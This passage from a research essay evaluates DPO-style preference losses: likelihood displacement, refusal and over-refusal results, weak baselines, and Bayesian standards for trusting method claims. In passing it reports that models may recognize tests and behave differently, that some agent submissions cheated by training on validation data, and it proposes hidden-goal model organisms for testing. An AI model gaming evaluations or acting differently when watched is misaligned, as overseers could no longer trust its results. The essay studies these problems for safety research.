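Meng and colleagues acknowledged that SimPO "does not explicitly consider safety and honesty" and that UltraFeedback is mainly about helpfulness. But they saw some potential for safety in SimPO's TruthfulQA scores. Averaged over their four set-ups, SimPO scored 59.8, KTO 59.7, DPO 58.1, ORPO 56.2 and IPO 55.4, compared with 51.0 before preference training.

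These scores are weak evidence about safety. SimPO and KTO are effectively tied, and with the Mistral base model SimPO scored lower than DPO. Part of the improvement over SFT could also come from TruthfulQA prompts that contaminated UltraFeedback, if the training copy still included them. A model that avoids common misconceptions may also still help someone cause harm.

### How training can lower the preferred answer's probability

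Training with DPO can also make a model less safe even when the preferences are about safety. The loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, so both can become less probable as long as the gap widens. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may be unsafe. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

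A small example shows how the probability can go to an answer with the opposite meaning. Suppose a model can answer only "No", "Never" or "Yes", and we train it to prefer "No" to "Never". A language model turns the text so far into a vector $v$ and has a vector $w$ for each possible token. A token's score is the dot product $w \cdot v$, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. If we hold the token vectors fixed, training moves $v$ in the direction $w_{\text{No}} - w_{\text{Never}}$.

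In the made-up vectors below, the first number represents how negative a word is. The training direction is $(2,1)-(3,0) = (-1,1)$, and each token's score changes by the dot product of that direction and the token's vector.

| Answer | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (2, 1) | -1 | 60% | 9.8% |
| Never | (3, 0) | -3 | 30% | 0.7% |
| Yes | (-2, 1) | +3 | 10% | 89.5% |

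"No" started out twice as probable as "Never" and is now about 15 times as probable, so the loss has fallen. The loss would be the same for a model that answers "No" 90% of the time, "Never" 6.1% and "Yes" 3.9%, so DPO doesn't distinguish between the two outcomes. The training direction depends only on the difference between "No" and "Never", because what they have in common cancels out. Here the difference is mostly that "No" is less negative. "Yes" is even less negative, so training in this direction can make it more probable too.

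Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. They trained each model with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers and averaged the results over ten prompts. When OLMo 1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Displacement can also be harmless. When Llama 3 8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but much of the lost probability went to other spellings, such as lowercase "yes". IPO had similar effects.

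For longer responses, the team derived a measure of similarity that predicts which pairs cause the most displacement. Let $H(y)$ be the sum of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of a response. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\text{CHES} = H(y_w)\cdot H(y_l) - \lVert H(y_w)\rVert^2$$

A high CHES score means that the model represents the two responses similarly, and training on such a pair tends to lower the chosen response's probability. To check this, the team ranked UltraFeedback's pairs by CHES score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores. The number of edits separating the two texts, a measure suggested earlier, did not predict the effect.

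### Training a model to refuse less

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models refuse harmful requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. A judge model labeled each answer as a refusal or compliance, and the team marked refusals as preferred. If both answers had the same label, a reward model chose between them.

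After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B, with similar drops on held-out prompts. No competing goal explains the drop, because the training data contained only unsafe requests and nothing rewarded helpfulness.

The main cause was the choice of pairs. These models already refused most of the requests, so for more than 70% of prompts both answers were refusals. Training a model to prefer one refusal to another is much like training it to prefer "No" to "Never". Training only on pairs in which both answers complied also lowered the refusal rate.

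Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised the refusal rate above its starting point. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but beyond that the refusal rate fell again. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop, though it raised refusals less than filtering did. So did using SORRY-Bench's own human-labeled answers, which came from a wide range of models.

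The experiment shows that a standard procedure can have the opposite of its intended effect, but not how often this happens. Its prompts were all unsafe, and the two answers in most of its pairs meant nearly the same thing. By contrast, DPO on UltraFeedback left Tülu 2's safety score unchanged. The risk is greatest for teams that sample both answers in a pair from a model that already refuses most harmful requests.

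Much of the later work responded with new losses, even though filtering the data had worked better than changing the loss. *DPO-Shift* (2025) changes the weight on the rejected response. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) discusses the limits of two earlier fixes, an added SFT term and DPOP's penalty, and proposes a new variant, Bounded-DPO. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) adds a second level of optimization, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) uses preference pairs as noisy comparisons instead of fitting a fixed loss to them. These methods may well reduce displacement, but a higher probability for the chosen response does not by itself show that a model is safer.

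### Refusing too much

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test of harmful requests, so a safety comparison also needs a test of over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), DPO with preference pairs selected by standard sampling raised a model's safety score to 100%, but its accuracy on an over-refusal test fell as low as 51.82%. The paper's own method of building the pairs gave a better balance between safety and over-refusal with the same DPO loss.

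Direct comparisons of DPO variants on both kinds of test are scarce. One of the broadest is by Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*. They trained eight base models, from 7 to 12 billion parameters, with SFT and then with one of four losses, using a dataset that labels each response as safe or unsafe. Besides DPO and IPO, they tested SafeDPO, which reverses a pair if only the rejected response is safe, and their own variant, Suan:

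$$-\log\sigma\big(\log\pi(y_w) - \log\pi(y_l) + \tau\big) + \beta\sum_{y\,\in\,\{y_w,\,y_l\}}\log\cosh\frac{h(y)}{2}$$

The first term widens the gap between the two responses. The second term is zero when a response is as probable as under the reference model and grows as its probability rises or falls from there, so it directly discourages displacement.

The table averages their results over the eight models. The first column is the share of harmful requests in HarmBench that led to unsafe answers, and the second is the share of harmless requests in OR-Bench that the models refused. A model judge rated helpfulness from 1 to 5 on 129 AlpacaEval prompts.

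| Method | Unsafe answers (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 39.6 | 1.9 | 4.3 |
| DPO | 4.8 | 31.7 | 3.9 |
| IPO | 26.3 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| SafeDPO | 5.1 | 20.6 | 3.2 |
| Suan | 11.6 | 4.0 | 4.4 |

DPO would have ranked first if only harmful requests had been tested, but it had the highest over-refusal rate. Suan appears to offer the best balance, with the same over-refusal rate as IPO and less than half as many unsafe answers as IPO.

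However, the baselines were probably weak. Cherednichenko and Klypa write that they trained the baselines with the default settings from the original papers, but their appendix gives a learning rate of $2\times10^{-4}$ for DPO, 200 times the original default. They used a form of LoRA, which usually needs a higher learning rate, but some of the models still look damaged. After DPO, DeepSeek 7B scored 19.7% on MMLU, a four-choice test on which guessing gives 25%. Gemma 2 9B had a helpfulness score of 2.13 after SafeDPO, compared with 2.81 before any fine-tuning.

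Suan also had a tuning advantage, because its developers chose $\tau$ with Llama 3.1 8B on three of the tests they later reported. They did try several betas for DPO and SafeDPO on the same model, and found Suan more helpful and less prone to over-refusal at every beta. This supports their claim, but a fair comparison would also need to test the baselines at lower learning rates.

DPO made models refuse far too much in Cherednichenko and Klypa's study and far too little in the one by Razin and colleagues, though the chosen responses lost probability in both. The preference pairs probably explain the difference. Cherednichenko and Klypa used the dataset's safety labels to contrast safe responses with unsafe ones, so training the model away from the rejected responses moved it toward refusing. When most of the rejected responses are refusals, the same training moves the model toward compliance.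 We therefore can't predict from displacement alone whether a model will become more or less safe.

Good results on both kinds of test would show only how a model responds to those requests. A model with the intended goals could give the same answers as one that had only learned which prompts call for a refusal. These experiments cannot distinguish between the two, so they offer almost no evidence about alignment in the sense of having the right goals.

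### Safety scores that track general ability

Some tests described as measuring safety or alignment may mostly measure how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues combined dozens of models' scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then calculated how strongly each safety benchmark correlated with it. The correlation was strong for several benchmarks, including TruthfulQA and MT-Bench, but not for some tests of bias and of resistance to manipulation. On some measures of dangerous knowledge, more capable models were less safe. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety, and they recommend that developers of safety benchmarks report the correlation with capability.

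A safety property can still matter when the correlation is high. If larger models repeat fewer misconceptions, their users benefit. But the correlation means that the improvement would probably have come anyway, so that improvement is poor evidence that a particular safety method works.

The result also applies less directly to DPO variants, because it compares different models, while a variant paper usually trains the same model several ways. Training can move one model's scores in opposite directions. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, SimPO raised the TruthfulQA score of Llama 3's instruct model from 51.7 to 60.7 but lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 68.7% to 50.7%. General capability can't explain the TruthfulQA gain, though a change in style or contaminated data might.

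### Weak baselines in safety research

Methods designed specifically for safety have had the same trouble with baselines. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) break a model's internal activity into many features, some of which seem to match human concepts. Many researchers hoped to steer models by turning these features up or down. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods on two Gemma 2 models. Prompting for a concept steered the models best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs did worse than even a method that takes the model's average activity on text about a concept and subtracts its average activity on other text.

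Arad, Mueller and Belinkov replied in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025) that the choice of features had limited SAEs' performance. Many features respond when a concept appears in the input but have little effect on what the model writes. Selecting features by their effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective and brought SAEs close to methods trained on labeled examples. So the SAEs in the original comparison may themselves have been a weak baseline. Prompting also can't fully replace steering, because one reason to intervene inside a model is that it might not follow its instructions.

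Machine unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, has closer ties to DPO. One popular method, negative preference optimization, uses DPO's loss with only the rejected response, and researchers have since developed a version without the reference model, as SimPO did for DPO. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (Thaker, Maurya and colleagues, 2024) found that on unlearning tests, simple prompts and filters could do about as well as fine-tuning. A filter removes nothing from the model, so these tests measured only whether the knowledge appeared in the answers. This matters most when a developer releases a model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can leave out the filter.

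Feng, Xu and colleagues argued in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) that some tests for knowledge left after unlearning supply so much new information that they may teach the model what it was supposed to have forgotten. They also found that results varied widely across tasks. Better-tuned baselines would not fix this, because an unlearning method can pass one test and fail another even when it is run correctly both times.

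## How should a safety researcher weigh a new method claim?

A safety researcher who reads about a new preference loss has to judge how likely the reported gain is to be real and how sure they need to be before acting on it. A short calculation helps with both. The inputs below are illustrative guesses, but writing them down shows which ones affect the answer most.

### A worked example

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new variant beats a well-tuned baseline by a useful margin. That is plausible for an unchecked variant, since between a quarter and a third of the well-known methods held up in the checks from other fields, often with small advantages. Suppose also that the variant's inventors would report a gain 90% of the time if it were better and 50% of the time if it were not.

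Bayes' rule gives the updated chance. It is simplest to apply to odds, meaning the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{reported gain} \mid \text{better})}{P(\text{reported gain} \mid \text{not better})}$$

The starting odds are 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. Multiplying them by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, to account for the paper gives odds of 0.2. The chance rises only from 10% to about 17% because a useless variant would have led to a similar paper half the time.

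Now suppose that a team with no stake in the result compares the two methods with equal tuning. The comparison would detect a real advantage 90% of the time and, when there is none, would report one 5% of the time. If it finds an advantage, the odds that the advantage is real are multiplied by 18, to 3.6, and the chance rises to about 78%.

The 50% false-positive rate may be too low. If researchers report the best of 20 runs for a new method but run the baseline only once, the new method will score higher about 95% of the time even if the two are equally good. With a false-positive rate of 80%, a positive result would raise the chance that the new method is better only from 10% to 11%.

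The second comparison is also weaker evidence if it shares data or a judge with the first. Suppose that a fifth of the false gains in papers come from a quirk of the judge or the preference data, such as a judge's bias toward a style that the new loss encourages. Suppose also that a comparison using the same judge and data would repeat 90% of those gains and 5% of the others. Its false-positive rate is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 22%.

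| Starting chance | After the paper | After the paper and an independent comparison | After the paper and a comparison with the same judge and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 40% | 13% |
| 5% | 9% | 63% | 28% |
| 10% | 17% | 78% | 45% |
| 25% | 38% | 92% | 71% |
| 50% | 64% | 97% | 88% |

A researcher who initially gives the claim a 2% chance of being true should still doubt it after one good comparison, while one who starts at 25% can be fairly confident. For a researcher who starts at 10%, reusing the first comparison's judge and data for a second leaves that probability 33 percentage points lower than using new ones would, so a researcher planning a second comparison should change at least one of them.

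Changing the judge takes less compute because it requires no new training. Mahadik and colleagues had two model judges, one from the Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, rank the same nine DPO settings at each model size. The two rankings correlated at 0.90 to 0.98 for models with 1.7 billion parameters or more, but at -0.27 at 0.6 billion, possibly because the answers were too similar to tell apart. High agreement makes it unlikely that one judge's quirks produced the ranking, though the two judges could still share a bias.

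### Questions to ask about a paper

A careful paper can provide much of the evidence that the independent team would. If its methods cut the false-positive rate from 50% to 20%, a reported gain raises the chance that the claim is true from 10% to 33%. If they cut the rate to 5%, the chance rises to 67%. The questions below help a reader judge which of these rates is closest to a given paper's, and how far its claim extends.

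1. How many settings did the team try for each method, and over what range? If only the new method had a search, keep the false-positive rate at 50% or higher. If the baseline's best setting was at the edge of its range, treat the baseline's score as a minimum.
2. Did the team run the baseline itself? If it copied the score, treat the result as a comparison of two whole recipes, which may say nothing about the loss.
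3. How many training runs did each method get, and did they really differ? With one run each, an AlpacaEval 2 lead of less than about five points is inconclusive under the assumptions used earlier. If several seeds gave identical training losses, count them as one run.
4. Did the gain appear in more than one model family and at more than one size? If not, restrict the claim to models like the one tested.
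5. Did the team report a test that it had not used to choose settings? If not, disregard the score on the test it tuned for and look at the others.
6. Did the team release its code, its models and their answers to each prompt? A release makes the claim much cheaper to check. Without one, expect to wait longer for an independent comparison, and don't raise the estimate in the meantime.
7. Did the team measure a safety outcome? If not, the claim is about chat quality or whatever else the tests covered. If so, check that the tests included both harmful and harmless requests, since likelihood displacement can make a model refuse less even when its training data favor refusals.

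Tuning comes first because the choice of settings mattered more in the Qwen3 experiments than the choice to use DPO at all.

The fifth question needs care because a second test may be too similar to the first. Mahadik and colleagues compared how tests ranked the same DPO settings. Pairs of chat tests mostly agreed, with average correlations between 0.47 and 0.84 depending on the model's size. A team that tunes on AlpacaEval 2 and reports Arena-Hard has therefore partly tuned for Arena-Hard too. Pairs of tests with fixed scoring rules had average correlations between -0.10 and 0.27, so a good result on one barely helps predict the result on another.

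Li gives an example of how much a method's ranking can depend on the benchmark. At 1.5 billion parameters, SGRPO, an online form of GRPO, scored 58.0% on GSM8K, the highest of any method and 8.9 points above DPO. On the harder MATH problems, it ranked fourth.

SimPO's paper does fairly well on this list, though it tests DPO over only a narrow range of betas and doesn't measure safety directly. A reader in 2024 might have put the false-positive rate at 20% and concluded that SimPO had about a one-in-three chance of being usefully better than well-tuned DPO. That would have been a good reason to try SimPO, but not to drop DPO.

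### Standards for different decisions

How sure a researcher needs to be depends on what happens if the claim is false. Suppose that acting on it brings a gain $G$ if it is true and a loss $L$ if it is false. Acting pays off on average when the chance $p$ that it is true satisfies

$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

The ratios in this table are again illustrative.

| Decision | Loss if wrong, relative to gain if right | Chance needed |
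|---|---|---|
| Trying a variant once alongside DPO | one-ninth | 10% |
| Making it the default for experiments | equal | 50% |
| Building months of work on it | 4 times | 80% |
| Relying on it in a safety argument | 99 times | 99% |

At 17%, the variant in the example is worth trying, especially if a training run costs under $100, but it isn't yet a good default. A shared default is also useful because researchers who all use DPO can compare results and already know many of its failures. Someone studying how preference training affects refusals, for example, gains little from a loss that scores two points higher on chat but has failures nobody has documented.

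A researcher choosing a default should also ask whether the loss is the right thing to change. At 1.5 billion parameters, SGRPO's lead over DPO was more than twice as large as ORPO's lead over DPO, but SGRPO needed a program that could check the answers and two GPUs per run instead of one. Switching to online training may help a math or code project more than any offline variant would, but a project on open-ended advice may have no program that can check its answers.

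Building on a method means designing something that works only if the method does, such as a safety intervention that modifies SimPO's loss. The 78% in the example falls just short of the 80% standard, even after an independent comparison. The sensible next step is to spend a week rerunning the comparison with the project's own model and data. This takes little time compared with months of work, and it also tests whether the method suits the project's set-up.

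### Relying on a method in a safety argument

A safety argument is a case that the risk from a system is acceptably low. With a second independent comparison as good as the first, the researcher could be 98.5% confident, up from 78%, that the loss produces better chat answers. That is close to the 99% standard, but better chat answers are no reason to think that a model trained with the loss has the intended goals.

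A review from October 2026 shows that alignment training can contribute little to a judgment that a model's risk is low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a group that evaluates the abilities and risks of advanced AI, assessed the AI company Anthropic's argument that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

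A safety argument based on limited capability is convenient because it holds whatever the model's goals are. A model that can't carry out a long plan without being noticed can do only limited harm. But the argument stops holding as models improve, and safety arguments would then have to rely more on evidence about training methods.

Anthropic was cautious about evidence from training in its *Risk Report* (2026). One of the report's main claims is that severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown to the company is very unlikely, and the report gives four lines of support for it. Anthropic calls such misalignment "unlikely" based on its experience with earlier models and its tests of current ones, but only "somewhat unlikely" based on the evidence about how it trained them.

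Two limitations that Anthropic lists apply to research on preference losses. Models' tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which makes results from an 8-billion-parameter model a weak guide to a much larger one. Models may also recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, so good behavior on a test may not carry over to real use.

A safety argument could rely on a training method, but only with evidence about the failure that the argument rules out, and a higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2 would not provide it. To test the method, for example, one team could deliberately train a model to pursue a hidden goal, a second could apply the method to that model, and a third could try to bring the bad behavior back.

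METR's review also has limits as an independent check. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They examined the company's reasoning but did not rerun its tests, so their conclusion rests mostly on the report's own evidence. Anthropic could also veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions. Even so, seeing unpublished examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

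### Are these standards too strict?

Demanding tuned baselines and repeated runs need not favor rich laboratories, because a fair comparison requires equal budgets, which can be small. Ahrabian and colleagues used about 86,000 GPU-hours to compare three methods on one model, which few university groups could afford. But suppose a team tries four settings for DPO and four for its own loss, then repeats the best of each with two new seeds. At 16 hours each, the time SimPO took to train Gemma 2 9B, these 12 runs would take 192 hours on one H100 and cost less than $800 at $4 an hour.

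A small group also loses little by choosing its settings at random. Mahadik and colleagues used the results of their Qwen3 runs to simulate several search strategies. With a budget of about two full training runs, none of the more sophisticated strategies was detectably better than random search, though some were with eight times that budget. The team also released the scores for every setting it tried, so a group that uses the same models and data can look up a good DPO setting and rerun it in its own code to get a well-tuned baseline with a single run.

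A group that can train only small models can't show that its method works on large ones, however fair the comparison. In such cases, reviewers could accept a claim limited to small models and leave tests on larger ones to someone with more hardware.

Another objection is that small gains add up. Five changes worth one point each would make a model five points better, yet a strict reader might reject all five because no single gain is large enough to detect. A team can address this by testing the changes together. With five training runs per method, a lead of about 3.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 would be significant under the assumptions used earlier, so a true five-point gain would usually show up. The team could then remove the changes one at a time to look for any that do harm. Sometimes the gains won't add up because two changes fix the same problem, as when length normalization and a length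 penalty both discourage long answers.

Strict readers may also make too much of null results. In the worked example, the independent comparison had a 90% chance of detecting a real advantage. If it found nothing, the chance that the variant is better would fall from 17% to 2%. If the comparison had only a 25% chance of detecting an advantage, a null result would lower that figure only to 14%. Li's 20-loss experiment had a chance of detecting a four-point advantage that was closer to 25% than to 90%, so it gives little reason to dismiss ORPO. A low chance of detection weakens positive results too. If the weaker comparison found a gain, the chance that the variant is better would rise only to 50%, compared with 78% for the stronger one.

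The last objection, that a good theoretical argument can justify a variant without any benchmark win, is partly right. We don't need a test score to know that KTO can use data that DPO can't. Azar and colleagues proved that DPO's optimum ignores the reference model when everyone prefers the same response, which is a fault whether or not IPO scores higher.

But a proof about the optimum doesn't show that the fault matters in ordinary training. The best evidence would be a direct measurement of the predicted problem. For IPO, a team could track whether DPO drives the rejected responses' probabilities toward zero in a normal run, and whether IPO prevents this at the same level of performance. Razin and colleagues did something similar for likelihood displacement with their CHES score. A theory that passes such a test deserves a higher starting chance. Raising that chance from 10% to 25% would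 raise the chance after an ordinary paper from 17% to 38%.

### When language models propose and test the losses

Language models can now write new losses, which makes variants even easier to produce. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024), Lu, Holt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to propose losses as code. They trained a model with each, reported its MT-Bench score back to GPT-4, and asked for another proposal. The search produced DiscoPOP, which blends DPO's logistic loss with an exponential one. The team then tested DiscoPOP on other tasks, including summarization.

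That last step matters more as researchers test more losses. Under the assumptions used earlier for 20 settings, if 100 losses are all exactly as good as DPO, the highest-scoring one will outscore a single DPO run by about 3.8 points on average.

A larger supply of variants probably also lowers the share that are useful. Suppose agents produce 1,000 losses, of which 10 are useful. A comparison with the same error rates as before would pass 9 of the useful losses and about 50 of the others, so only 15% of those that passed would be useful. A second comparison with new data and a new judge would leave about 8 useful losses and 2 or 3 useless ones, raising the share to 77%. Researchers may therefore need two good comparisons for variants found by automated search, though one was nearly enough for variants proposed by people.

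Agents can also run the comparisons. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how efficiently models choose experiments. The model being tested designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent does the programming. Each attempt is limited to 40 hours on one H100. The eight tasks cover work such as fine-tuning and modeling human preferences, and 24 experts attempted them under the same conditions.

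The best expert attempt needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The model's runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and easily verified results, so the finding may not extend to vaguer problems. But tuning a DPO baseline has both of those properties, and an agent that can do it for a few dollars in labor removes one of the usual excuses for a weak baseline.

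The study's design also suggests how to keep such comparisons fair. The model saw its scores on validation data, but a separate test set determined the final result. A second model looked for submissions that had broken the rules, and people confirmed its findings. A third of the invalid submissions had trained on the validation data. None of the final submissions from the newest models broke the rules, but an agent told to make a new loss win could still favor it in many ways that look legitimate, such as giving it a wider search. The person in charge should fix the budgets in advance and prevent the agent from accessing the final test set.

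Evidence from inside a large company is more mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. A fair comparison requires both skills, because an agent could supervise a hundred training runs without trouble and still get the wrong ranking from a mistake in the code that generates the answers, like the duplicated start token that affected SimPO's models.

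Cheap agents don't make research equally cheap for everyone. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users at OpenAI ran up bills as high as $23,000 a day.

Agents are less reliable at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. It estimated that another human researcher would agree on 77%.

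*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with the papers that researchers later published. The agents found a field's broad directions but were much worse at matching its concrete approaches. Matching the field is an imperfect standard because an agent that had predicted alignment papers perfectly in early 2024 would have proposed many variants of DPO.

According to OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* report (September 2026), people at the company still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, for now. In preference training, this includes deciding what a comparison should measure. If researchers ask agents only for higher AlpacaEval 2 scores, the agents will find losses that raise those scores, and easier checks will confirm the gains, but no one will learn whether the models have become safer.
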